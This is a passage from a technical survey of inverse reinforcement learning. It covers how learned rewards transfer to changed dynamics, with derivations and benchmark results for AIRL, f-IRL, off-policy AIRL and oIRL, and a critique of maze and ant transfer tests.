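Start with the law under which every action leaves the agent where it is. Then d(s,a,s) = (1 − γ) g(s), so d(s,a,s) is the same for all actions, and we can define Ψ(s) = d(s,a,s)/(1 − γ). Next, take a law under which action a moves the agent from s to x, all other actions keep it in s, and it can never leave x. The actions that stay put require g(s) = Ψ(s) and g(x) = Ψ(x). For action a, this leaves

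d(s,a,x) = Ψ(s) − γΨ(x)

which is potential shaping with Φ = −Ψ. The rewards that transfer to all dynamics are therefore the true reward and its shaped versions, with the shaping term evaluated at the actual next state.

If r and r̂ both depend only on s and a, then d cannot vary with x, so Ψ must be constant and r̂ equals r plus a constant. Theorem 5.2 is therefore true for state-action rewards if the true reward is state-only. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly concludes that, for state-action rewards, the learner has to recover the expert's reward up to a constant, not just up to potential shaping. These requirements are demanding because "all dynamics" includes some very strange environments. A reward that only has to work on dry and wet floors can differ from the true one in more ways.

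### Rewards on states and actions

The argument for r(s,a) is that some actions use fuel, cause wear or cost money, and these amounts stay the same when the dynamics change. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the state-only assumption too strict for some environments. They learn a state-action reward from an encoding that they train to contain little information about the next state.

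In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) restrict themselves to state-only rewards. They argue that a learner should not recover a reward for taking a particular action, because the actions needed to reach a goal, and so the quality of any action, depend on the dynamics. An action's long-term value does depend on the dynamics, but its immediate cost need not. For example, the price of electricity is the same whether the floor is wet or dry. The argument is still sound as a warning about IRL, which may return an advantage function that mixes immediate costs with long-term values. The choice between state-only and action-dependent rewards therefore depends on whether the designer has some way to separate costs from long-term values.

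A reward can take the restricted form r(s,a) = g(s) + c(a), where each action contributes the same amount in every state. With 100 states and 4 actions, this form has 103 free parameters instead of 400. It is a special case of making the reward a linear combination of chosen features, which *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests.

Shaping can still enter the learned reward if each action changes the potential by the same amount everywhere. For example, suppose the potential in a corridor is k times the robot's position. Away from the walls, the shaping term is γk for moving right and −γk for moving left, plus a term that depends only on position. The restricted form can represent this as a cost of moving left. The pattern breaks at the right-hand wall, where "right" has no effect, but the learner can detect this only if the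 data include the expert's behaviour there. Otherwise, the learned reward could make a robot drive the wrong way if its controls are reversed in the target environment.

### Rewards on transitions

A reward on transitions can depend on the state an action leads to, which matters once the dynamics change. In the charging-station example, a state-action reward learned on the dry floor still assigns the short path a reward of 10 on the wet floor, even if it contains no shaping.

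A state-only reward can often solve this problem too, by assigning −100 to the state at the bottom of the stairs. A reward received on arrival in a state is equivalent to that reward divided by γ, received one step later while the agent is in that state. The designer needs r(s,a,s′) only when the reward depends on a combination of start, action and outcome that the state does not record, such as a toll for crossing between two zones.

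The drawback is that the data determine so little of the reward. In the earlier three-state example, action L leads from S to the good state G under P and to D under P′. Suppose r̂ matches the true reward everywhere except that it assigns 20 to the transition from S to D by action L, which never occurs in the source data. Under P′, L is worth 20 according to r̂ and R is worth 9, so the planner takes L and gets no reward. Any value above 9 would have the same effect. This error cannot occur with a state-only reward, because the reward for leaving S is the same whatever the agent does.

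This problem affects most of the reward. In a deterministic environment with 100 states, each action in a given state leads to one next state, so the reward for the other 99 can take any value. A neural network will extrapolate values for them, with no evidence that they are right. This is harmless only for transitions that remain impossible in the target environment. The adversarial method of Fu and colleagues avoids the problem by training with a reward on transitions and transferring only its state-dependent part.

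A designer who can observe the expert under several dynamics can rely less on a restrictive form of reward than one who has demonstrations from a single environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations under each available transition law, then choose the laws that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They report that this greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed for transfer.

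| Form | True rewards it can represent | Source-specific content it can absorb | What a noisy expert leaves undetermined | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(s) | Goals and hazards that are visible in the state | Shaping, if all actions in each state lead to the same expected potential; action costs that reappear as penalties on states | A constant, under the condition of Cao and colleagues | The task is about reaching or avoiding states, and action costs are small or already known |
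| r(s,a) | Goals, hazards and action costs | Shaping averaged over the source dynamics; average outcomes of risky actions | One number per state | Action costs matter, and outside knowledge or demonstrations under other dynamics can separate them from long-term value |
| r(s,a,s′) | All of these, plus costs that depend on the outcome of a step | Any redistribution across next states that keeps the source average | One number per state, the split across possible next states and all values for impossible transitions | The outcome matters in a way the state does not record, and the data or a known formula cover the transitions of the target environment |

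## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning step by step

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to separate a reward from its shaping during learning. The reward it learns on transitions has a state-only part, which the user keeps for the target environment, and a shaping part, which the user discards.

### The discriminator and the policy

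AIRL takes its training scheme from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Here the samples are the steps of a policy and the real data are the expert's steps. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

The algorithm learns the function f and gets π(a|s), the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, directly from the policy.

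1. Collect expert trajectories, and start with an arbitrary policy and an arbitrary f.
2. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
3. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D is high on expert steps and low on the policy's steps.
4. Give each step the reward log D − log(1 − D).
5. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method, then return to step 2.

Since 1 − D = π/(exp(f) + π), the reward in step 4 simplifies to

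log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so step 5 optimises f with entropy regularisation and α = 1.

Suppose in some state the expert chooses the first of two actions 60% of the time and the second 40%, while the policy chooses them 20% and 80% of the time, and exp(f) equals the expert's probabilities. Then D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 for the first action and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33 for the second. The rewards are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the policy shifts towards the first action. Once the policy matches the expert's probabilities, D is ½ for both actions and both rewards are 0.

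Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, uses an ordinary classifier without the π(a|s) term. When the policy matches the expert, that classifier returns ½ for every step, which makes it useless as a reward. AIRL's discriminator also returns ½ at that point, but because its formula includes π(a|s), exp(f) must equal π, so f still contains information about the expert.

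The formula comes from Chelsea Finn and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016 for whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented that version, the discriminator overfitted easily and the method failed on all but the simplest of their imitation tasks, so they score single steps instead.

### Where an unrestricted f ends up

Let η_E(s,a) and η_π(s,a) be the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. With equal amounts of data from both, the best possible classifier returns η_E/(η_E + η_π). Setting D equal to this gives exp(f)/π = η_E/η_π. Each occupancy is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action, so

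f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( η_E(s) / η_π(s) )

The second term is positive in states that the expert visits more often than the current policy does. It changes whenever the policy changes, and Ni and colleagues point out that even a fully trained discriminator therefore doesn't contain a fixed reward while the policy is still training. A reward saved before training ends would partly reflect which states the policy was visiting too rarely at that point.

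When the policy matches the expert, the visit frequencies are equal and the second term vanishes. This leaves f = log π_E, which for an entropy-regularised expert with α = 1 equals Q_α − V_α, the soft advantage function. As explained earlier, a planner that optimises this function with the same entropy bonus copies the expert under any dynamics.

Fu and colleagues also argue that the loop performs maximum-likelihood IRL, which raises the reward of the steps the expert takes and lowers the reward of the steps that an optimal agent for the current reward would take. Finding this optimal agent after every small change to the reward takes a lot of computation, so AIRL uses its current policy instead and corrects for the difference with weights. Ni and colleagues show that these weights are correct only when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator is optimal. The derivation therefore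 establishes the right end point, but it does not guarantee that training moves towards it.

A discriminator trained only against the latest policy can also lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is a problem because a new agent that starts from scratch will behave like those earlier policies. Fu and colleagues reduce this loss by including policy samples from the previous 20 iterations in step 3.

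### Splitting the reward from the shaping

To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues give f a particular form:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Both g and h are learned, and the loop stays the same except that the discriminator now also receives the next state. Because g cannot depend on the action, only γh(s′) can represent the expert's preference for one action over another, by being higher for the state that the preferred action leads to. At the end of training, the user keeps g.

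In the earlier three-state example, action L leads from S to G, where the reward is 1 per step, and action R leads to D, where it is 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, log π_E is about 0 for L and −9 for R, and it is exactly 0 in G and D, where the agent has no choice. An unrestricted f would equal these values. With the split, f = 0 in G and D means that g(G) = 0.1 h(G) and g(D) = 0.1 h(D). The difference of 9 between the two actions means that 0.9 [h(G) − h(D)] = 9, so h(G) is 10 higher than h(D), and g(G) is 1 higher than g(D), which is the true difference in reward. If the two actions swap destinations, a planner that uses g takes R and reaches G.

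The general proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. The expert's advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the soft value function. Setting f equal to it and collecting the terms in s on the left gives

[ g(s) − h(s) ] − [ r(s) − V(s) ] = γ [ V(s′) − h(s′) ]

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must have the same value at every successor of s. If the dynamics also satisfy the decomposability condition from the previous section, V − h equals a single constant k in all states. Substituting this back gives

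h(s) = V(s) − k and g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)k

The value function, which is the unwanted shaping, has gone into h, and g is the true reward up to a constant.

The proof fails if g can depend on the action, because g = log π_E with h = 0 then fits the expert exactly as well as the true reward with h = V, and nothing in the loss favours the true reward. Adding h to a state-action reward allows h to absorb the shaping but does not ensure that it will.

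Fu and colleagues compared the two versions in the small random environments of the earlier transfer test. Every action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, all other actions earned 0, and the agent started in state 1. They stored g and h as tables and computed the policy by soft value iteration, which avoids the errors of neural networks and approximate policy training. After they shifted the learned rewards to a common mean, the state-only version matched the true reward, while the state-action version had learned a shaped advantage. This explains why only the state-only reward worked under a new transition law. The paper describes the transition matrices only as randomly drawn. If actions had several possible outcomes, the theorem does not cover this result.

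### When an action has several outcomes

In a stochastic environment, the advantage contains the expected value of the next state, but f contains h only at the next state that occurred. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The estimate is correct on average if h = V, but training with it can still give the wrong reward.

Suppose an agent starts each round in S and has three actions. "Safe" leads to M, "direct" leads to H, and "gamble" leads to H or L with equal probability. The agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in M, 4 in H and 0 in L, and γ is 0.9. An expert with α = 1 chooses "direct" about 81 per cent of the time, "gamble" 13 per cent and "safe" 5 per cent. Given the transition law, these frequencies determine the three rewards up to a common constant.

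For D to be ½ on every step, f must equal log π_E(a|s) whatever the next state is. After "gamble", this requires h(H) = h(L). But the expert prefers "direct" to "gamble", so h(H) must be higher than the value that fits "gamble". No h satisfies both conditions. The true reward with h = V fits "direct" exactly but violates the first condition, because V is higher in H than in L.

When the policy already matches the expert, the best-fitting discriminator is a compromise. The state L occurs only after gambles, so h(L) takes the value that fits "gamble" exactly, which gives L a reward of 2. H mostly follows "direct", so its reward is close to correct, at about 3.9. M keeps its reward of 1. The learned reward now ranks L above M, so if H became unreachable in the target environment, the planner would choose L, the worst state. The training loop doesn't settle at these values either, because a policy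 trained on them would gamble about 29 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the expert, and the discriminator would then adjust again.

The cause is a familiar bias in reinforcement learning, which arises when a squared error is computed from a single sampled next state. Near D = ½, the classification loss is approximately proportional to the squared difference between f and log π_E. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains for squared Bellman errors that a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expected value, but squaring the error adds the variance of the sampled value. AIRL can reduce this extra loss by making h more similar across the possible outcomes of an action, and g then changes to compensate.

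### Adding a transition model

The obvious remedy is to use the expected value of h instead of a sample. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, do this with a learned transition model P̂:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator has the same form as before but no longer needs the next state. P̂ is an ensemble of neural networks that predict a Gaussian distribution over next states. The algorithm updates P̂ in every iteration and uses it to generate short artificial trajectories for training the policy. Early in training, when P̂ is poor, the algorithm relies mostly on real data. In the gambling example, replacing R(s,a) with a state-only g would make an exact fit possible, with rewards of 1, 4 and 0 up to a common constant.

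Zhan and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the agent's interaction with the environment. With 10 expert trajectories, it scored 889 on Half-Cheetah against 464 for AIRL, and 2,509 on Walker2d against 1,171, even though AIRL had ten times as many environment steps. The experts scored 1,567 and 3,109. In an ablation, a large part of the improvement in sample efficiency came from the artificial trajectories, so the new shaping term does not account for all of the gain. Without noise, the method scored 6,510 on Half-Cheetah, about half the expert's score and well below the 10,102 of an imitation method without a transition model. Zhan and colleagues suspect the cause was accumulated errors in the transition model P̂.

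They also bound the effect of these errors. If P̂ differs from the true transition law by at most ε in total variation, then for every reward that explains the expert under the true law there is one that explains the expert under P̂ and differs from it by at most

γ/(1 − γ) · |S| · ε · R_max

where |S| is the number of states and R_max the largest possible reward. With 16 states, γ = 0.9 and a model error of only 1 per cent, this is 1.44 R_max, which is larger than any single reward. The bound says that a nearby reward exists, not that the algorithm finds it.

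For transfer, the method has the same weakness as other methods that learn state-action rewards. R(s,a) can absorb the averaged shaping term, so nothing forces the shaping into h. Zhan and colleagues prove that their shaping preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics, provided the average uses the dynamics in which the agent is acting. Moving the whole of f to a new environment with the old P̂ would bring back the error e(s,a) derived earlier. Their tests on the control tasks measure imitation in the training environment, so they don't reveal this problem.

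### f-IRL: matching state frequencies

Ni and colleagues' method, f-IRL, does not use the shaping function. It searches for a state-only reward whose entropy-regularised policy visits each state as often as the expert does. The "f" stands for f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, and is unrelated to AIRL's f.

Let ρ_E(s) be the expert's distribution over states, ρ_θ(s) the distribution of the optimal policy for the current reward r_θ, and T the length of an episode. For one common divergence, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gradient with respect to the parameters θ is

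−1/(αT) · cov( Σₜ ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

where the covariance is over the agent's trajectories. A trajectory has a high first sum if it passes through states that the agent visits too rarely. A step against the gradient raises the reward of states that tend to occur on such trajectories, including states that merely lie on the way. In this way the update takes into account how the optimal policy would respond to a change in the reward.

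In each iteration, the algorithm trains the policy on the current reward, estimates the ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ and updates the reward. A discriminator can estimate the ratio as D/(1 − D), but that is its only role, and the reward is a separate network. The method needs no expert actions, and a user can even specify the desired distribution over states directly.

In 2020, Ni and colleagues tested whether the finished reward could train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. With a single expert trajectory, the new policies reached 82 to 102 per cent of the expert's score on four locomotion tasks. Their version of AIRL scored below zero on Half-Cheetah. They did not run this test for AIRL on the other tasks because it had already failed to imitate the expert there.

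The derivation of f-IRL also has difficulty with random transitions, because it assumes that the optimal agent's trajectories occur with probability proportional to their probability under the dynamics times exp(return/α). In the gambling example, this formula implies that a gamble ends in H 98 per cent of the time because H has a higher reward, although the agent cannot influence the outcome. Zhan and colleagues explain that methods relying on this formula can become risk-seeking in stochastic environments. Ni and colleagues also mix expert trajectories into the covariance when these are available, which speeds up learning but biases the gradient until the agent matches the expert.

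### Off-policy AIRL: reusing old experience

The original AIRL discards most of its experience after each policy update. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stores all experience in a buffer and trains the policy with soft actor-critic, which can learn from old data and has its own entropy bonus.

AIRL's usual reward did not work with soft actor-critic. Arnob compared four versions on a simulated ant, using a single random seed. The best by a wide margin trained the policy directly on g(s), without the shaping terms or −log π. The usual reward may have failed because it already contains an entropy bonus, so soft actor-critic counts entropy twice. Ni and colleagues also combined AIRL with soft actor-critic, which may partly explain their poor results.

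In theory, dropping the shaping terms is harmless, because g and f have the same optimal policies. However, the discriminator's formula corresponds to a temperature of α = 1, and Arnob fixed soft actor-critic's temperature at 0.2 on the ant. A policy that is optimal for g at this temperature is less random than the expert that g describes, so the discriminator and the policy cannot both be optimal with D = ½. The method still imitated well. After a million steps, it outperformed a strong imitation method on two of four standard tasks, and after two million it was comparable on the other two.

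Arnob also corrects how AIRL handles the end of an episode. AIRL recovers the reward only up to a constant, which is harmless only if all episodes are equally long. Many implementations give no reward after an episode ends, so a constant of +1 encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and a constant of −1 encourages it to end the episode early. Following earlier work on imitation, Arnob treats the end as an absorbing state with a learned reward r_end and adds γ r_end/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step. A constant that also applies to the absorbing state adds the same total to every episode, so it no longer encourages the agent to prolong or shorten episodes.

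### oIRL: a reward for each option

Some tasks consist of parts, such as walking to a door and then pushing it open. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to options, which are actions that last for several steps. Each option ω has its own policy π_ω and a probability of stopping in each state, and a higher-level policy chooses the next option.

Every option has its own discriminator, in which π_ω replaces π, and its own state-only reward:

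f_ω(s,a,s′) = g_ω(s) + γV_Ω(s′) − V_Ω(s)

Here V_Ω(s) is the average value of the available options in state s, weighted by how often the higher-level policy chooses them. All options therefore share the same shaping term and differ only in reward. Because an option's effects continue after the current step, the loss for a step also includes the discounted loss of the following steps, either under the same option or, if it stops, under a new one. Estimating this requires short additional simulations, and *oIRL* leaves reducing this computation to future work.

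According to the accompanying analysis, each g_ω converges to the true reward plus a constant c_ω. This fits poorly with the motivation for the method, since all options would then learn the same reward instead of one for each part of the task. The constants also matter more than in AIRL. If walking has a constant of 0.5 and pushing has 0, the higher-level policy gains an extra 0.5 for every walking step, so it may keep the robot walking when it should push. The error bound in *oIRL* therefore includes the largest c_ω, and it does not shrink to zero with more training unless the constants do.

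## Transfer tests in simulated control tasks

AIRL's guarantee assumes a deterministic environment, a perfectly trained discriminator and a true reward that depends only on the state. In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested how well this guarantee holds in continuous control, where neural networks replace tables, using two transfer tests that many later papers reused. In both tests, they trained a new policy on the learned reward in the target environment and scored that policy with the true reward, which none of the algorithms had access to.

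### The maze and the ant

In the maze, a point mass must reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The way round the wall is on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target environment. The dynamics change only near the wall, but an agent that repeats the demonstrated movements hits the wall.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL and GAN-GCL, an older version that scores whole trajectories, each with a state-only and a state-action reward. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the new agent to the goal. With state-action rewards, the agent tried to take the old path, as one would expect from a reward close to the expert's log-policy. GAN-GCL scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only reward, and a policy learned with GAIL scored −29.9. For comparison, agents that Arnob later trained on the true reward in these mazes averaged about −7.4.

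The ant is a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forward. In the target environment, its two front legs are shorter and almost powerless. Arnob explains that the same action produces 1/150 as much torque in the disabled joints as in the healthy ones. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled ant has to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, so the old gait no longer works.

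On this test, state-only AIRL scored 130.3. The GAIL policy scored −58.8, although it had been nearly optimal on the healthy ant. GAN-GCL scored −44.8 with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one, so restricting the reward to states was not enough. Fu and colleagues think GAN-GCL could learn a transferable reward in principle, but it had already performed poorly on the original task. A policy trained directly on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) scored 315.5. All scores are averages over five runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

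### What the gap to the true reward shows

On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL reached 41 per cent of the score of the policy trained on the true reward. It closed about half of the gap between that policy and the copied policy, which scored −58.8. Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal behavior", which overstates the ant result. Still, no other method they tried got the ant to move forward at all, which shows that the learned reward contains the goal of moving forward separately from the gait.

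The gap has two possible causes. The learned reward may be wrong, for instance because the discriminator was imperfect or because the true reward includes action costs. Or the reward may be sound, but the optimiser may have failed to find the best gait for it. AIRL keeps samples from earlier policies to make the reward easier to optimise from scratch, but Fu and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem.

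Using the learned reward, including any entropy bonus, to score the policy trained on the true reward can help distinguish the two causes. If that policy scores higher than the one trained on the learned reward, the optimiser missed a better solution. If it scores lower, the learned reward gives the worse policy a higher score, and a stronger optimiser may not help. Fu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

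The score of 315.5 is not a reliable upper limit either. Arnob trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on the disabled ant's true reward for a million steps and averaged 1,089 over ten seeds. The two papers may differ in details such as episode length, so the scores may not be directly comparable. If they are, TRPO was far from the best possible gait even with the true reward, and the regret of a policy that is optimal for AIRL's reward could be much larger or smaller than the published gap.

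### Reruns with other algorithms

*f-IRL* gave similar results on the disabled ant in 2020. Ni and colleagues report 141.1 for their method and 145.5 for maximum entropy IRL, an older method that they also restricted to state-only rewards. They could not match AIRL's published performance, so they took the scores for AIRL and GAIL from the original AIRL paper. Their score for the true reward, 315.5, is also identical to the one in that paper. However, they trained their own policies with SAC, so the scores they compare come from different optimisers. They also list GAIL at −29.9, which is its score in the maze, not on the ant. *f-IRL*'s small lead over AIRL therefore means little. The comparison with maximum entropy IRL is more informative because it shows that an older method did as well as *f-IRL* once its reward was state-only.

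Arnob's off-policy AIRL succeeded in the maze, although with high variance between runs, and failed on the disabled ant. SAC can find a gait for this ant, as its score of 1,089 shows, so the failure must come from the learned reward or from how the second stage of training used it. The second stage may be at fault because Arnob continued training the policy that had learned to imitate the healthy ant instead of starting from scratch, and notes that such a policy explores little. Arnob also tried a policy that combines several smaller networks. Using eight networks reduced the variance in the maze, but the method still failed on the ant.

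Letting an expert take up to the first 100 steps of each episode also helped in the maze. If this expert knew the target maze, the agent got help that a user with only source demonstrations would not have. Arnob suspects that the disabled ant's particular proportions may have favoured the original method, and does not conclude that off-policy AIRL cannot handle a changed body.

Other papers report better results than the original. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a regulariser based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. It reports scores close to the expert's in all five trials for policies retrained in a maze with a moved wall and on an ant without working front legs.

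*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) presents a method that learns from demonstrations of several related tasks and infers from a new demonstration which task the agent should do. In the paper's version of the ant test, the disabled ant turned in the demonstrated direction and crawled on its two healthy legs. The original AIRL failed in this setting, but this does not contradict the 2017 result, because AIRL learns a single reward and was not designed for several goals. A variant of GAIL clearly failed to recover a reward, because its discriminator ended up giving the same output everywhere.

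*OPIRL* (2021), another off-policy method, followed the original protocol with a changed maze and two ants with altered bodies. In its tests, no other IRL method got close to optimal performance when the maze changed. The evidence for AIRL's own score on the disabled ant is rather thin. Ni and colleagues reused that score because they could not match it, and Arnob's test with a modified algorithm failed.

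### Is the choice of optimiser to blame?

In a 2024 paper on random matrices, Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the reinforcement learning algorithm used with AIRL, not in AIRL's design. They start from the rank condition discussed earlier, which requires P̄ − I to have rank |S| − 1. Here P̄ is the transition matrix averaged over the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states.

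In a complex environment, nobody knows P̄, so the paper treats it as random. Each entry is drawn from an exponential distribution, and each row is then divided by its sum, which makes every row equally likely. The paper proves that, with high probability, one singular value of P̄ − I is exactly 0 and the others differ from 1 by at most about |S|^(−1/4) when |S| is large, or about 0.14 for 2,500 states. The matrix therefore meets the rank condition, and small errors in it would not change this. The proof also covers obstacles that rule out many transitions from a small number of states. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the theorem.

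The random matrix is a poor model of a maze, however, because it describes an environment in which the agent can jump from almost any state to any other in one step. In a corridor of 900 cells, where the expert moves left or right with equal probability and stays in place if it hits an end wall, the smallest nonzero singular value of P̄ − I is 1 − cos(π/900), or about 0.000006. The matrix therefore barely passes the rank test. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since the singular values move further from 1 as the maze's barriers get wider. As shown earlier, even passing the test doesn't guarantee a transferable reward, so the theorem can't rule out reward recovery as the cause of a failed transfer.

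In the second part of their argument, Zhang and colleagues claim that off-policy training makes reward learning unstable by increasing variance. On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learn from the current policy's data, while off-policy algorithms such as SAC also reuse data from older policies. An off-policy method can correct for the mismatch with the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. This ratio averages 1, but its variance grows as the policies move apart. Standard SAC doesn't use the ratio, though, so the derivation doesn't directly apply to the algorithm they blame.

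Their experiments are more convincing than the theory. They learned rewards with PPO or SAC inside AIRL, then trained new policies on those rewards with either PPO or SAC, and tested all four combinations on five transfers with five seeds each:

- from a maze with the opening on one side to its mirror image,
- from two different mazes to a more complicated one,
- from the healthy ant to the disabled ant,
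- from the healthy ant to one with legs twice as long.

The new policies performed nearly as well as policies SAC trained on the true reward in all five transfers when PPO was used in the source environment and SAC in the target. They did poorly when SAC was used in the source environment, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Using PPO in both environments beat the remaining methods on the mirrored maze but did worse overall than PPO followed by SAC. Changing the number of expert samples from 10,000 to a million made little difference.

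This design separates the two kinds of failure better than the earlier papers did. If SAC trains the new policy in both cases and only the reward from PPO works, the reward from SAC must be worse, or at least much harder to optimise. If the reward comes from PPO in both cases and SAC trains a better policy with it than PPO does, PPO failed to optimise a usable reward. The disabled ant thus seems solvable with a state-only reward, and part of the gap in the 2017 paper may be due to TRPO.

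The pseudocode leaves some doubt about what produced these results, because it uses the full discriminator reward, f − log π, in the target environment instead of the state-only part g. After perfect training, the full reward would be zero everywhere. This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode and not in the experiment, since Zhang and colleagues describe the transferred reward as disentangled throughout the text. Another group still needs to confirm the results. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also by Zhang and colleagues, reports on the same combination of PPO and SAC and covers many of the same transfers, so it is not an independent check.

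### Copying the policy instead of the reward

*oIRL* compares its method with AIRL on eight transfers. Its tests differ from those above because they run the policy trained in the source environment directly in the target environment, without retraining it on the learned reward. The scores below are averages over 100 runs, or 10 for the two grid mazes. The last column gives the scores of a policy trained with PPO on the true reward.

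| Target environment | AIRL | Two options | Four options | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with legs of double length | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Ant with one shortened leg | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Grid with a moved gap in a row of lava | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Grid maze with a moved blockade | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Long-legged ant in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
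| Ant with one shortened leg in a maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Long-legged ant pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ant with one shortened leg pushing a block | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

These results measure how well a policy copes with a change it was not trained for. Two rewards that lead to the same source policy would get the same score, even if one is the true reward and the other is the expert's log-policy. The improvement over AIRL may come from dividing the policy into options, but it isn't evidence that the learned rewards transfer. The claim that *oIRL* beats AIRL on both plain ant tasks is true only of the version with four options, and the margin is small on the long-legged ant, where every method failed.

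The AIRL baseline has the same problem. A policy copied from AIRL scored 0.28 in the long-legged ant's maze, but no one trained a new policy there on AIRL's reward, which is the use AIRL was designed for.

### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

Nearly all of these tests use either a point mass in a maze or an ant, and each one changes the dynamics in a single way. A reward that works with one moved wall may still fail with another. In a stricter test, Villin and colleagues (2026) generated random mazes, learned from 100 expert trajectories and reported the worst loss on a set of transition laws that the learner had not seen. The original AIRL tests did not include a worst-case score like this. Villin and colleagues also varied the number of transition laws available for demonstrations from 5 to 100. Choosing each new law based on the data so far helped even with a small set, but choosing all of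 them in advance did worse than a passive choice.

The experts are simulated too. Fu and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward with TRPO, and Arnob collected 50 trajectories from the five best SAC policies. SAC maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as AIRL assumes an expert does, so its demonstrations fit AIRL's model far better than a person's would. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how a reward learned from human demonstrations would transfer.

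The true rewards also favour state-only methods. The maze agent has to reach a place and the ant has to move forward, both of which are visible in the state, and any action penalties are small in comparison. A state-only method therefore loses very little on these tasks, and a method that could separate action penalties from shaping would gain almost nothing. A fairer benchmark would include a task in which the best behaviour in the target environment depends on an action penalty, such as one where a robot can either lift a box quickly or save energy.

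It is also unclear how much the methods were tuned to the target environment. Fu and colleagues chose their hyperparameters by grid search, using an entropy weight of 1.0 for the point mass and 0.1 for the ant, but don't state which score they used to compare settings. If they used the true reward in the target environment, the published scores depend on information a real user would not have, since anyone who could compute that reward could train on it directly. Arnob used the true reward to choose between four versions of the algorithm, though on the healthy ant. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing settings on one pair of environments and reporting results on another.

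Finally, the rule for ending an episode can reveal the task. If a maze episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, a learned reward of −1 in every state would be enough to solve the shifted maze. This reward would appear to transfer perfectly even though it contains no information about where the goal is. Similarly, if the ant's episodes end when it falls, a constant reward of +1 teaches it to stay upright.

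Arnob's correction for absorbing states, described in the previous section, and fixed-length episodes both remove this incentive for constant rewards. An easy control would be to train new policies in the target environment on constant rewards of +1 and −1 and report their scores next to those of the learned reward.

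## Rewards built on learned representations, and tests on robots

The state-only rewards that worked in the maze and on the ant cannot penalize actions, and they can still depend on details of the state that change with the robot's body. A designer can instead train a neural network, the encoder, to compress states or actions into a short list of numbers, called a representation or code, and define the reward on the code. If the code contains nothing specific to the source dynamics, the reward cannot depend on those specifics, so the training loss has to make the encoder leave them out.

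### Codes that do not predict the next state

Luo and colleagues start from GAIL, whose discriminator sees only the state and action. They argue that it can learn a shaped reward only if it internally predicts the next state. Their method, DARL, makes this harder by compressing the state and action with separate encoders and giving the discriminator only the two codes, together called z. They avoid a joint encoder because it could combine the state and action to predict the next state.

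The loss also penalises the mutual information between z and the next state s′, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since nobody can compute this quantity directly, DARL trains a further network q(s′|z) to predict the next state from the code. It then adds a weight η times the following term to the discriminator's loss:

E[ log q(s′|z) ] − E[ log q(s̃′|z) ]

Here s̃′ is the next state from another step, chosen at random. The encoders reduce the term by producing codes that fit the actual next state no better than a random one. The term is an upper bound on the mutual information if q is accurate enough.

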